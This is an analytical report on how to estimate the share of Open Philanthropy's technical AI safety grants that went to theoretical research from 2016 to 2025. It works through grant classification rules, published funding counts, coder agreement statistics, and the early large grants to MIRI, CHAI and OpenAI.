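# Theory's share of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, 2016 to 2025

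## The grants database and what "theory's share" means

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded work on the risks of artificial intelligence since 2015. It is the largest funder of AI safety by a wide margin, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders. Some of the money goes to people who prove theorems or work out arguments, and some goes to people who run experiments on AI systems. Open Philanthropy publishes a database of most of its grants, but the database does not sort them this way. Anyone who wants to know how much went to each kind of work between 2016 and 2025 has to sort the grants themselves, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

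### The funder and its AI grants

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), so it relies on Open Philanthropy's staff to find and recommend grants.

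Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the organisation had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion by the time it was renamed. The new name accompanied a plan to raise more money from other donors. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) put these donors' contribution in 2025 at over $200 million out of a total of more than $1 billion, so Good Ventures still supplied most of the money. The organisation also turned its programme areas into funds that outside donors can pay into. Most of its AI grants are now in a fund called Navigating Transformative AI.

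That fund, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, pays for technical AI safety, governance and policy work, and capacity building. Its page describes technical AI safety as research to make advanced AI systems more "trustworthy, robust, controllable, and aligned", and lists the other two categories separately. (An aligned system pursues the goals its developers meant it to have.) Capacity building means training programmes, events and other ways of getting more people into the field. A count of technical grants should therefore include a grant to find out whether a language model deceives its testers, but not a grant to draft rules for companies that build such models, which is policy, or one for a bootcamp for would-be safety researchers, which is capacity building.

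In practice, research grants are hardest to separate from training grants. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says that "the line can be fuzzy", and gives MATS, a research and seminar programme in Berkeley, as an example of a training programme it has supported. But the database also lists a $660,000 grant to MATS Research titled "AI Safety Research Expenses". People in such a programme learn by doing research, so it's not obvious whether the grant paid for research or training.

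### What an entry holds

DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the downloadable file, has five columns: grant title, recipient organisation, focus area, amount and date. The focus area is the programme label the funder files the grant under. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has a similar table, with a "Date of Award" column that gives the month and year. So the date is when the funder decided to give the money, and the recipient may spend it much later.

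The grants database has no column that marks research as theoretical or empirical, and none that separates technical research from policy or training. For years one focus area, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", covered all three. In one stretch of the database from about 2025, Open Philanthropy uses that label for a University of Texas at Austin project on AI safety and computational complexity theory (the mathematics of how much computing a problem requires). Nearby entries include $70,000 for improvements to a mathematics benchmark, $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips, and $140,382 for bootcamps. The complexity theory entry shows no amount, so any dollar count based on that listing would leave out what looks like a clear case of theory. A second grant to the same university, $885,000 for "AI Safety Research", is labeled "Global Catastrophic Risks", so a search by the AI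 label would miss it.

For some grants, a reader can make a fair guess at the kind of research from the title, as with "Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits". But the title "Timaeus — Operating Expenses", an entry of $1,557,000, doesn't indicate what kind of research Timaeus does.

For many grants, a little more information is available. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that the organisation, which he co-founded, would no longer write in detail about every grant. For grants it didn't write about, the entry would still normally give the date, amount, recipient and focus area. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organisation still published short summaries of most grants until mid-2025. These often describe the project in a sentence or two. For later grants, someone sorting the entries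 must rely on the title and whatever the recipient publishes.

### Theoretical, empirical and mixed work

The sorting here goes by the main product of the research.

Theoretical work is research that mainly produces definitions, proofs, mathematical models or conceptual arguments. One example is a proof that no efficient test can catch every hidden fault of a certain kind in a computer program. A mathematician can produce this proof without an AI system, and its correctness depends only on the reasoning.

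Empirical work is research whose main product is experiments or measurements on AI systems. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark*, a copy of one of the funder's summaries, describes a $517,693 gift to build a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents do data science. The researchers give the tasks to the agents and record the scores.

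A grant is mixed if it pays for both theoretical and empirical work and nobody has stated the split. One topic in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical safety projects, would often produce such grants. The topic is estimating how likely a model is to do something very bad that is too rare to find by trying random inputs. A team might derive an estimation method on paper from the structure of the model's internal activity, then run it on real models to check the estimates. If one grant pays for both steps, no public figure shows how much went to each.

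Two sorts of research are hard to classify under these definitions. One is proofs about trained neural networks, such as a theorem that networks trained in a certain way will, under stated assumptions, settle on simpler solutions before complicated ones. This work counts as theoretical because its main product is a proof. But many people in AI safety associate "theory" with agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning and goal-directed agents, whose best-known home is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To them, a theorem about neural networks looks like ordinary machine learning research. Such work can also be partly empirical. The theorem only matters for safety if its assumptions hold in networks that people actually build, and the paper that contains the proof will often also contain the measurements needed to check this.

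A grant can also pay for a small experiment that tests a theory. For example, a researcher might spend a year on a mathematical account of when a network stops memorising its examples and starts to generalise, then train twenty small networks over a weekend to check the prediction. The weekend's work is empirical because it produced measurements, but nearly all the money paid for the theory, and the experiment would be of little interest without it. Someone sorting papers might classify the published result as an experiment, but someone sorting grants should probably classify the grant as mixed, or as theoretical if the summary makes the proportions clear.

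Sorting grants by what the research produces is easier to check than sorting them by purpose, meaning whether the researchers wanted to understand something in general or to fix a particular system. Purpose is arguably closer to what people care about when they ask about theory, but it is hard to judge from outside, and most safety researchers would say they want both. The funder's own groupings don't settle which work counts as theory either. Open Philanthropy sorted the 21 research areas of its 2025 call into five clusters by approach to safety and warned of "overlap and ambiguity" in the result. One area, "Toy models for interpretability", covers small, simplified stand-ins for large networks, which a researcher can either analyse with pencil and paper or train and measure.

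### The share

Theory's share is a fraction:

theory's share = dollars granted for theoretical work ÷ all dollars granted for technical AI safety in the same period

Each part of that formula involves a choice that somebody else could reasonably make differently.

This report measures theory's share in dollars. A count of grants would give the $18,548 that SecureBio received for a biological capabilities dashboard the same weight as the Timaeus grant, which is 84 times as large. Counting grants is useful to a researcher who wants to know how many theory proposals get funded, but it is a poor guide to where the money went. It would probably overstate theory's share of the money, since a theorist needs little beyond a salary while an experimenter also has to pay for computing.

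The total used as the denominator affects theory's share at least as much as the amount granted for theory. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, but these cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. If theory grants came to $20 million in 2025, a figure invented for illustration, they would be 5.7% of the $351 million. If technical research made up only half of that total, they would be 11.4% of the technical money.

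Smaller decisions about the total also add up. One is whether to include Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, which supported doctoral students, as research or leave it out as training. Open Philanthropy entered each yearly class as a single sum under the AI label, and the classes of 2019 to 2022 come to $7,465,000. Anyone who includes this money also has to decide what kind of research each class was doing.

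A grant can be counted in the year it was awarded or spread over the years in which it is spent. The funder's summary gives the Cambridge benchmark grant a term of two years. A count by award year puts all $517,693 in the year of the decision, while a count by years of spending puts about $259,000 in each. The choice hardly matters for a grant of this size, but it matters a good deal for one like the more than $70 million over two years that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended in 2026 for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Under the award-year rule, one such grant to an empirical lab can make theory's share fall sharply one year and recover the next, even if funding for theorists has not changed. Counting by years of spending would measure research activity better, but the database has no column for duration and the summaries give it only sometimes. The award year is therefore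 the practical choice, and it is safer to read several years together than to rely on one.

The treatment of mixed grants is the last choice. Call the dollars in theoretical grants T, in mixed grants M and in empirical grants E. The same total, T + M + E, then goes under three different counts:

- narrow count: T ÷ (T + M + E)
- split count: (T + ½M) ÷ (T + M + E)
- broad count: (T + M) ÷ (T + M + E)

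The narrow count includes only grants whose stated purpose or recipient is mainly theoretical. The recipient matters for general support, which an organisation may spend on any of its work. General support goes into T in full if the institute mostly proves theorems, and into M if it does a good deal of both theory and other work. The split count adds half of each mixed grant to the narrow count, and the broad count adds the whole.

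The broad count exceeds the narrow count by M ÷ (T + M + E), the share of the money in mixed grants, and the split count falls halfway between them. The split count is a convention and shouldn't be treated as a best estimate, because there's no evidence that mixed grants spend half their money on theory. The narrow and broad counts are more useful as a rough range, though the true share could fall outside it. A mainly theoretical institute may run a few experiments that the narrow count includes as theory, and an empirical lab may employ a theorist whose work even the broad count leaves out.

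Here is how the rules work on five invented grants, all from the same year, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Invented grant | Amount | Kind | Narrow | Split | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about idealised agents | 1.0 | Theoretical | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| General support for an institute that does both proofs and experiments | 4.0 | Mixed | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| A theory of generalisation, with tests on small networks | 0.5 | Mixed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
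| Attempts to make language models break their rules | 3.0 | Empirical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A benchmark for AI agents | 1.5 | Empirical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.0 | | 1.0 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Theory's share | | | 10% | 32.5% | 55% |

Depending on the count, theory's share of the money in the same five grants can therefore be a tenth or more than half. By number of grants, the three counts give shares of 20%, 40% and 60%. Adding $5 million of training and policy grants to the total lowers the dollar shares to 6.7%, 21.7% and 36.7%. If the institute spends its $4 million evenly over two years and the other grantees spend all of theirs in the first year, the first year's shares are 12.5%, 28.1% and 43.8%.

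The institute's classification affects the result more than all of this. If someone reads its publications and concludes that it is mainly theoretical, its $4 million moves from M to T, and the narrow count rises from 10% to 50%, while the broad count stays at 55%.

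## The published counts of Open Philanthropy's AI grants

Several people have added up Open Philanthropy's AI grants, usually to find out how much it spends on AI safety or whether the amount is growing. Thomas Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted online in October 2024, comes closest to measuring theory's share, because it sorts the grants by kind of research and includes "Theory" as a category. Barnes mainly wanted to know how much of the money went to evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, and he worried that too little went to making the models safe.

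### Barnes's count

Barnes spent a few hours categorizing the grants. He downloaded the funder's list, kept the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and marked each as "Policy" or "Non-Policy". He then labeled every non-policy grant with a research area, such as evaluations, field building or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), or with "Multiple" or "Other". He usually went by the grant's name and only occasionally looked further. Finally, he merged the areas into five clusters: "Empirical", "Theory", "Forecasting & Evaluating", "Fieldbuilding" and "Other".

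On this count, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical safety grants so far in 2024, and 68% of the money was for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Barnes subtracted the evaluation money from each year's total to see how the rest had changed.

| Year | Technical grants without evaluations | Change from the year before |
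|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62,089,504 | |
| 2023 | $43,417,089 | −30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10,808,390 | −75% |

That is a fall of 82.6% over the two years. The projection appears to be linear. 32% of $28 million is about $9.0 million for ten months, which scales to $10.8 million for twelve.

Barnes's written findings contain no dollar amount or percentage for theory, for 2024 or any other year. He gave the breakdown by cluster only in a chart and a linked spreadsheet. If 68% of the 2024 money went to evaluations, theory received at most the other 32%, or about $9.0 million. Barnes wrote that this remainder was split between interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field building and "other approaches". Theory would have to be among the "other approaches", which suggests that its share was small, though a one-line summary is weak evidence.

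Even the chart's exact numbers would not directly give theory's share. Barnes's total is too large a denominator because it includes field building, which is capacity building rather than research. His Theory cluster is probably too small a numerator. He labeled grants that covered several areas separately, so the cluster may well exclude general support for an institute that does both proofs and experiments. A mathematical account of how networks store information could also easily be classed as interpretability, which sounds empirical. The cluster is therefore closest to a narrow count, and a broad count would require going back to the individual grants.

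Evaluations are empirical work, so they belong in the denominator when calculating theory's share for 2024. That denominator would be the $28 million, rather than the $9.0 million Barnes got by excluding evaluations.

### Nadeau's reply and the later totals

Max Nadeau replied for Open Philanthropy in the post's comments. He agreed with most of the post and confirmed that many of the past year's technical grants had come through the benchmarks call. His two main objections were to the total and to Barnes's interpretation of the evaluations.

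Nadeau said the $28 million total was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with the figures for 2022 and 2023, because two months of 2024 remained and Open Philanthropy had not yet listed some approved grants on its website.

Barnes's count, which was missing the last two months of the year, was a large underestimate. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put the year's commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million, and a year later gave the figure as $46 million. Barnes had found 56% to 61% of those amounts. The missing months explain only part of the gap, since the year's total would have been $33.6 million at the rate Barnes observed. The other $12 million to $16 million must come from faster grantmaking in those two months, grants that the funder posted late, or differences in what the totals include.

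The later totals also change the estimate of spending outside evaluations. Berger reported spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents in 2024. That leaves $21 million to $25 million for everything else, which is about twice what Barnes projected and a fall of roughly 60% to 66% since 2022. These numbers are rough because Barnes's 2022 figure includes field building while Berger's 2024 figure is for research projects, which exaggerates the fall. But some evaluations aren't benchmarks for agents, so the 2024 remainder may be smaller than $21 million.

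Barnes was right that funding for technical work other than evaluations fell sharply after 2022 and that evaluations were the largest item in 2024, though they took about half of the money rather than two thirds. The published counts don't support the figure of more than 80%. They also raise the most that theory could have received in 2024 from about a third of the money to about half. The fall in funding didn't last, as Berger put technical safety giving in 2025 at $157 million, across more than 200 grants.

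Nadeau also disagreed with Barnes about the value of evaluations. Barnes feared that they would give people an excellent understanding of when dangerous systems emerge, but wouldn't stop anyone from building them or lead anyone to act. Nadeau accepted that evaluations don't create new technical ways of making AI safer, but argued that they change what people are willing to do. If tests show what models can do and that their capabilities are rising, companies and governments may put more effort into safeguards, including ones that cost money or slow them down. For the same reason, he disagreed that very few of the technical grants were directly focused on making systems safe.

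Some evidence supports the first half of Nadeau's argument. Berger wrote that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the new benchmarks to measure whether AI can help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics, so the results were reaching people who could act on them. Whether those people then spent more on safeguards than they otherwise would have is much harder to establish. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, argued that evaluations can identify risks but that safeguards are needed to reduce them.

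This disagreement doesn't affect theory's share, because grants for evaluations fund empirical work whether or not the results influence anyone. In their essay, Berger and Oehlsen divide the funder's AI work into "visibility" into what AI can do, "safeguards" against the worst outcomes, and "capacity", meaning people and institutions. Theory has no category of its own. A proof about when a monitoring method works would presumably count as a safeguard, as would experiments on the same method.

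### What a grant's name reveals

Grant names are a worse guide to theory than to most other kinds of research, but sorting by name is quick and often works. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern University $562,128 for "Large Language Model Interpretability Research", and most people could guess from the name that most of this paid for experiments.

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $2,047,268 for "Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars", the training programme known as MATS. According to Berger, MATS began as a side project of some students who thought there should be a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Some of its scholars do theoretical research, but the grant pays for training, so the word "Theory" in the name could mislead someone counting theory grants.

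Open Philanthropy made at least three other grants for the same programme in 2022, worth $3,003,507 together. Their titles have only the abbreviation "SERI MATS", so a coder who relied on names could easily put the first grant in Theory and the other three in Fieldbuilding. Barnes didn't say in the post where he put any of them, and he may have known the programme well enough to avoid the mistake. The first grant, $2.0 million, is 3.3% of his 2022 total without evaluations. If real theory grants made up 5% of that total, the error would raise Theory's share to 8.3%.

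A grant's title can also fail to show that it funded theory. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit known for mathematical and conceptual work on alignment, grants of $265,000 and $1,250,000, both titled "General Support". By the end of that year the centre was also running evaluations of language models, so a coder needs to know what it was working on in 2022 to classify the grants.

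A search of the titles for "theory" would find both the MATS grant and the University of Texas grant for complexity theory. Open Philanthropy listed the Texas grant without an amount, so only the $2.0 million MATS grant, which was for training, would add to the total.

Sorting by name probably undercounts theory. Grants for experiments often have the technique or the kind of model in their titles, while a theorist's grant is more likely to be called "general support" or "AI alignment research". This is a guess from reading the titles, and a single large grant for MATS in the wrong cluster could outweigh the undercount.

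The earlier split between policy and technical grants has similar problems. One of the largest AI grants of 2022, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was for "AI Trends and Impacts Research", which could plausibly count as either policy or technical work.

### One coder or two

Barnes sorted all the grants himself and wrote that there were "definitely errors" in the sorting, which is reasonable for a few hours' work. Using one coder also has an advantage, because if he defined theory in the same slightly odd way every year, its share would be wrong but the trend might still be about right. But finding out how much the result depends on the coder requires a second person to sort the same grants without seeing the first person's labels.

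Counting how often two coders agree is very misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two people sort 100 grants into theory and everything else. Each marks 8 grants as theory, but only 3 grants are marked by both. They still agree on 90 of the 100 grants, because both put most of them in the other category.

| | Second coder: theory | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: theory | 3 | 5 | 8 |
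| First coder: other | 5 | 87 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 grants, but 87 of those are obviously not theory. Of the eight grants that the first coder calls theory, the second coder agrees on only three.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by asking how much better the coders did than chance. Two people who each marked 8 grants at random would both say "theory" 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time and both say "other" 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the time. They would therefore agree on 85.28% of the grants without reading any of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could have been:

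κ = (0.90 − 0.8528) ÷ (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.32 is only "fair" by a common rule of thumb. A coder who marked no grants as theory would agree with the first coder on 92 grants, two more than the second coder did, but would get a kappa of 0. If the two coders had agreed on 6 of their 8 theory grants instead of 3, kappa would be 0.73.

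The totals can also hide the disagreement. If all 100 grants were the same size, both coders would report that theory's share was 8%, even though they had mostly picked different grants. A reader would take the matching results as confirmation. So the coders have to compare their labels grant by grant, not just their percentages. They should also report kappa for the theory label separately, because agreement across all of Barnes's categories would mostly reflect how easy it is to recognise a benchmark.

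### Totals, trends and the size of grants

Kappa gives every grant the same weight, but Open Philanthropy's grants vary enormously in size. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which Stephen McAleese updated in January 2025, puts the funder's total spending on AI safety at about $336 million. The average grant was $1.67 million, which implies roughly 200 grants, and the median was about $257,000. The average is 6.5 times the median, which means that a small number of very large grants account for most of the money.

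Vasco Grilo had noticed the same thing in 2022, when he analysed 107 of the funder's AI grants for a work trial at the research group Epoch. After a commenter questioned his statistics, he tested the grant sizes and found that they did not follow a normal distribution but could well follow a lognormal one, in which the logarithms of the amounts are normally distributed. A lognormal distribution with McAleese's median and average would put about three quarters of the money in the largest tenth of the grants, or 20 grants out of 200. This estimate is rough, because it mixes two data sets and assumes that the curve fits, but it suggests that a coder should take the most care over those 20 grants, since they affect theory's share more than the other 180 do.

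Grilo looked mainly for trends, fitting straight lines to the grants after adjusting them for inflation. Grant size showed no trend. The annual total rose by about $9.3 million a year from 2015 to 2021, and the line accounted for 42% of the variation between years (R² = 0.42). But he had only seven annual totals, and the p-value was 0.11, so if there were no trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would still turn up about one time in nine. His standard error of $4.88 million implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −$3 million to +$22 million a year. Grilo thought this line could be projected forward more meaningfully than the one for grant size, which is true but a weak endorsement, since grant size showed no trend. Barnes's totals for the following years fell steeply, but they leave out policy and evaluations, while Grilo's include everything under the AI label.

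Grilo notes in a footnote that the focus areas in Open Philanthropy's downloadable file didn't match those on its website. Only 3 grants in the file had the label "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and he took the website to be correct. Two years later, Barnes began by downloading the list and filtering for that label. Open Philanthropy had evidently fixed the file by then, since his totals are far too large and varied to come from three grants. But if a few dozen grants had still been mislabeled, Barnes's method would not have caught the error.

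Neither Grilo nor McAleese separated theory from other research. McAleese's total covers more than research on making AI safe, since his examples of AI safety grants in 2023 include $6.9 million for Epoch, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, and $245,000 for a MATS programme run by the company Conjecture. The earlier estimates he lists, such as the estimate of about $40 million for 2019 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, are also for AI safety as a whole. Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, a volunteer database of donations, records each gift's donor, recipient, date and cause area. Users can find AI safety grants there, but must decide for themselves which ones paid for theory.

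The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, but it doesn't divide them by kind of research either. The count includes policy and capacity building as well as technical work. Berger reported more than 200 technical grants alone for that year, so the public list is probably missing some of them.

### Surveys of research without the money

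Other people have sorted the research itself, which avoids relying on uninformative grant titles. The best-known example is a yearly survey. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists active research agendas, and its compilers hoped to help funders see "what has already been funded and how much (but this proves to be hard)". Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 towards that edition, according to Longterm Wiki. It filed the grant under a separate capacity-building programme, where Barnes's filter would have missed it.

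The compilers stopped tracking funding for the 2025 edition, and their *Methodology* page states that they don't collate public funding figures. The page also explains why grants would be difficult to match to their categories. An agenda can span several papers and organisations, the same work can appear in more than one place, and one organisation can work on several agendas, so a grant to that organisation has no single category.

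The 2025 edition names funders for many agendas and estimates how many people work on them, but multiplying staff by a typical salary would give only a rough estimate of spending. The staff estimates are ranges such as 10 to 50 people, so the result could be wrong by a factor of five. An agenda also often has several funders, so Open Philanthropy's share would still have to be worked out. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) also counts organisations and staff, but it divides them into technical and non-technical, which doesn't separate theory from other technical work.

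*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history of the field built on a table of 323 events, comes closer because it assigns grants to research directions, including agent foundations. That category is narrower than theory because it leaves out theorems about neural networks. The history also has a broader family, "foundations and strategy", whose share of recorded events falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This fall is weak evidence that theory declined, because the family includes forecasting and general strategy, the first period has only nine events, and the percentages are shares of the events collected rather than of money.

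The table in the *Genealogy* lists 79 individual grants from all funders combined, fewer than the 107 that Grilo found from Open Philanthropy alone four years earlier. The Open Philanthropy grants in the table add up to $176.8 million, but the *Genealogy* gives $304.5 million when it uses the funder's annual totals. So at least 42% of the larger figure is not assigned to any research direction.

Missing grants can badly distort a share, as the figures for interpretability show. The *Genealogy* counts about $1.0 million of interpretability grants from all sources, and concludes that scientific attention to the subject has far outpaced its funding. But McAleese lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6 million for interpretability, to the non-profit EleutherAI in November 2023. Since the *Genealogy*'s table missed that grant, it could have missed theory grants just as easily, and probably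 more easily, because they tend to be smaller.

Barnes had technical funding falling from a peak in 2022, but the *Genealogy*'s annual totals for Open Philanthropy peak in 2021, at $81.7 million. The peaks may differ because the *Genealogy* uses a technical total for the years that have one and the funder's full total for the rest. For 2024 it uses about $28 million, the October figure that Nadeau had already called too low, while noting that the funder's own figure was about $50 million.

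## The early years, 2016 to 2021: large grants to MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI

Theory's share from 2016 to 2021 depends mostly on seven grants to three organisations: MIRI, OpenAI (then a non-profit AI lab) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year |
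| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | 2 years |
| 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | 5 years |

The large grants to MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI total $62.1 million, almost half of which went to OpenAI. Misjudging one of these three recipients could make an estimate of theory's share badly wrong, even if every smaller grant of the period were classified correctly.

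### How Open Philanthropy decided what to give MIRI

In 2016 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, so its grants are the obvious place to look for theory funding. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave it $500,000 for one year.

Open Philanthropy put a lot of work into that decision. MIRI picked five of its best recent results. Two of the funder's technical advisers and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the four that MIRI had written up. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed it up as what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might have produced in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research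 was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to society-transforming AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway, partly because it didn't trust its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge MIRI's work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy wanted more researchers in the field and a wider range of approaches, and it hoped that MIRI's new machine learning agenda would go better. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right goals, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. It saw a case for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year and chose one that would signal its attitude. Even if all the money paid for theory, the 2016 grant is therefore poor evidence of how much Open Philanthropy valued theory.

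MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to a stronger result, logical induction, which is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A year later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a new grant of $3.75 million. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the grant. A well-regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably, and Open Philanthropy had by then made more AI grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it now saw a more robust case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

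Open Philanthropy also aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget from then on. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy had a committee decide the size of its grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes the pros and cons as much the same as before, and attributes the amount, $2,652,500 over two years, to the committee's aggregated judgments. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the $7,703,750 it awarded in 2020, though Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750.

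*Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how Open Philanthropy's staff and outside advisers voted on funding for several organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each member divided a set budget among the organisations and could vote to save some of the money. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes, so the result could differ a lot from what most members wanted. For example, if five members each divided $20 million, and three gave MIRI $1 million while the other two gave it $12 million, MIRI would get $5.4 million, more than five times what the majority favoured.

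This makes the jump between 2019 and 2020 hard to interpret. One or two members may have changed their minds, or the committee may have had more money to give away. The other organisations on the list didn't have to work on AI, so the members weren't choosing between theory and experiments.

MIRI was also growing quickly. It spent about $1.75 million in 2016 and, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, of which $4.38 million came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's yearly support rose almost ninefold, as MIRI's budget roughly quadrupled and the share that Open Philanthropy paid roughly doubled, from 29% to 59%. A funder that always covered half of MIRI's budget would also have given much more to theory in 2020 than in 2016, even if its opinion of theory had not improved.

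### OpenAI and the share in 2017

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was eight times the size of its grant to MIRI in the same year. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than from the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger arrangement. It argued that if society-transforming AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. Working closely with OpenAI therefore seemed more likely to have a large impact than supporting any particular line of research.

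So the funder wasn't deciding between theory and experiments here either, but the grant has an enormous effect on theory's share. The simplest way to see this is to count just three grants from 2017: MIRI's, OpenAI's and $2.4 million that Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a deep learning group led by Yoshua Bengio. In millions of dollars, MIRI's share with and without OpenAI is:

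3.75 ÷ (3.75 + 30 + 2.4) = 10.4%

3.75 ÷ (3.75 + 2.4) = 61.0%

The second figure is too high because Open Philanthropy made other technical grants that year. It gave Stanford University $1,337,600 for safety research by Percy Liang and three graduate students. Liang had earlier received $25,000 to take part in the funder's investigation, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,450,016 to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* gives their initial topic as how robots misbehave when someone specifies their objective wrongly.

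| Grants in the 2017 total | MIRI's share with OpenAI | MIRI's share without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and Montreal | 10.4% | 61.0% |
| The same, plus Stanford and Berkeley | 9.6% | 41.8% |
| The same, plus a policy grant included by mistake | 9.3% | 35.7% |

The policy grant in the last row is the $1,536,222 described in Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, which has the same focus area as the technical grants. Including it barely changes the share if OpenAI is counted in the total, but lowers it by six percentage points if OpenAI is excluded. Misclassifying a grant changes the share more when the total is smaller.

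A few borderline grants could also be counted. Longterm Wiki records $100,000 to the Future of Life Institute, an outreach and research organisation, mainly to help run a call for technical research proposals. Open Philanthropy filed it under global catastrophic risks rather than AI. Counting it would lower MIRI's share from 41.8% to 41.4%. Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI in July 2017 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that helps university researchers. Even if that support came to $500,000, MIRI's share would only fall to 39.6%.

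The university grants create a different problem because they let researchers change direction. Bengio's group could spend its money on whatever safety projects seemed most promising, and some of those may have been theoretical. If MIRI's work was all theory, MIRI's share of the funding is better read as a minimum for theory's share than as an estimate of it.

Whether to include the OpenAI grant depends on what the fraction is for. Strictly, the denominator should contain only money for technical safety research, but OpenAI mostly worked on advancing AI in general at the time and could spend the grant on that too. If a third of the $30 million had paid for safety research, MIRI's share of the full 2017 list would be 19.8%, though there is no public figure for the true proportion. Leaving the grant out gives a better idea of how the funder divided money among kinds of research, since it chose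 OpenAI for other reasons. But anyone who adds up the technical grants filed under the AI label will include all $30 million, which will make the 2017 share look tiny.

### What MIRI did with its general support

The sums so far include all of MIRI's money as theory. That is reasonable for 2016, when MIRI planned to divide the grant between agent foundations and the machine learning agenda, which it had barely begun. It is less clearly reasonable for the later grants, because MIRI changed its work.

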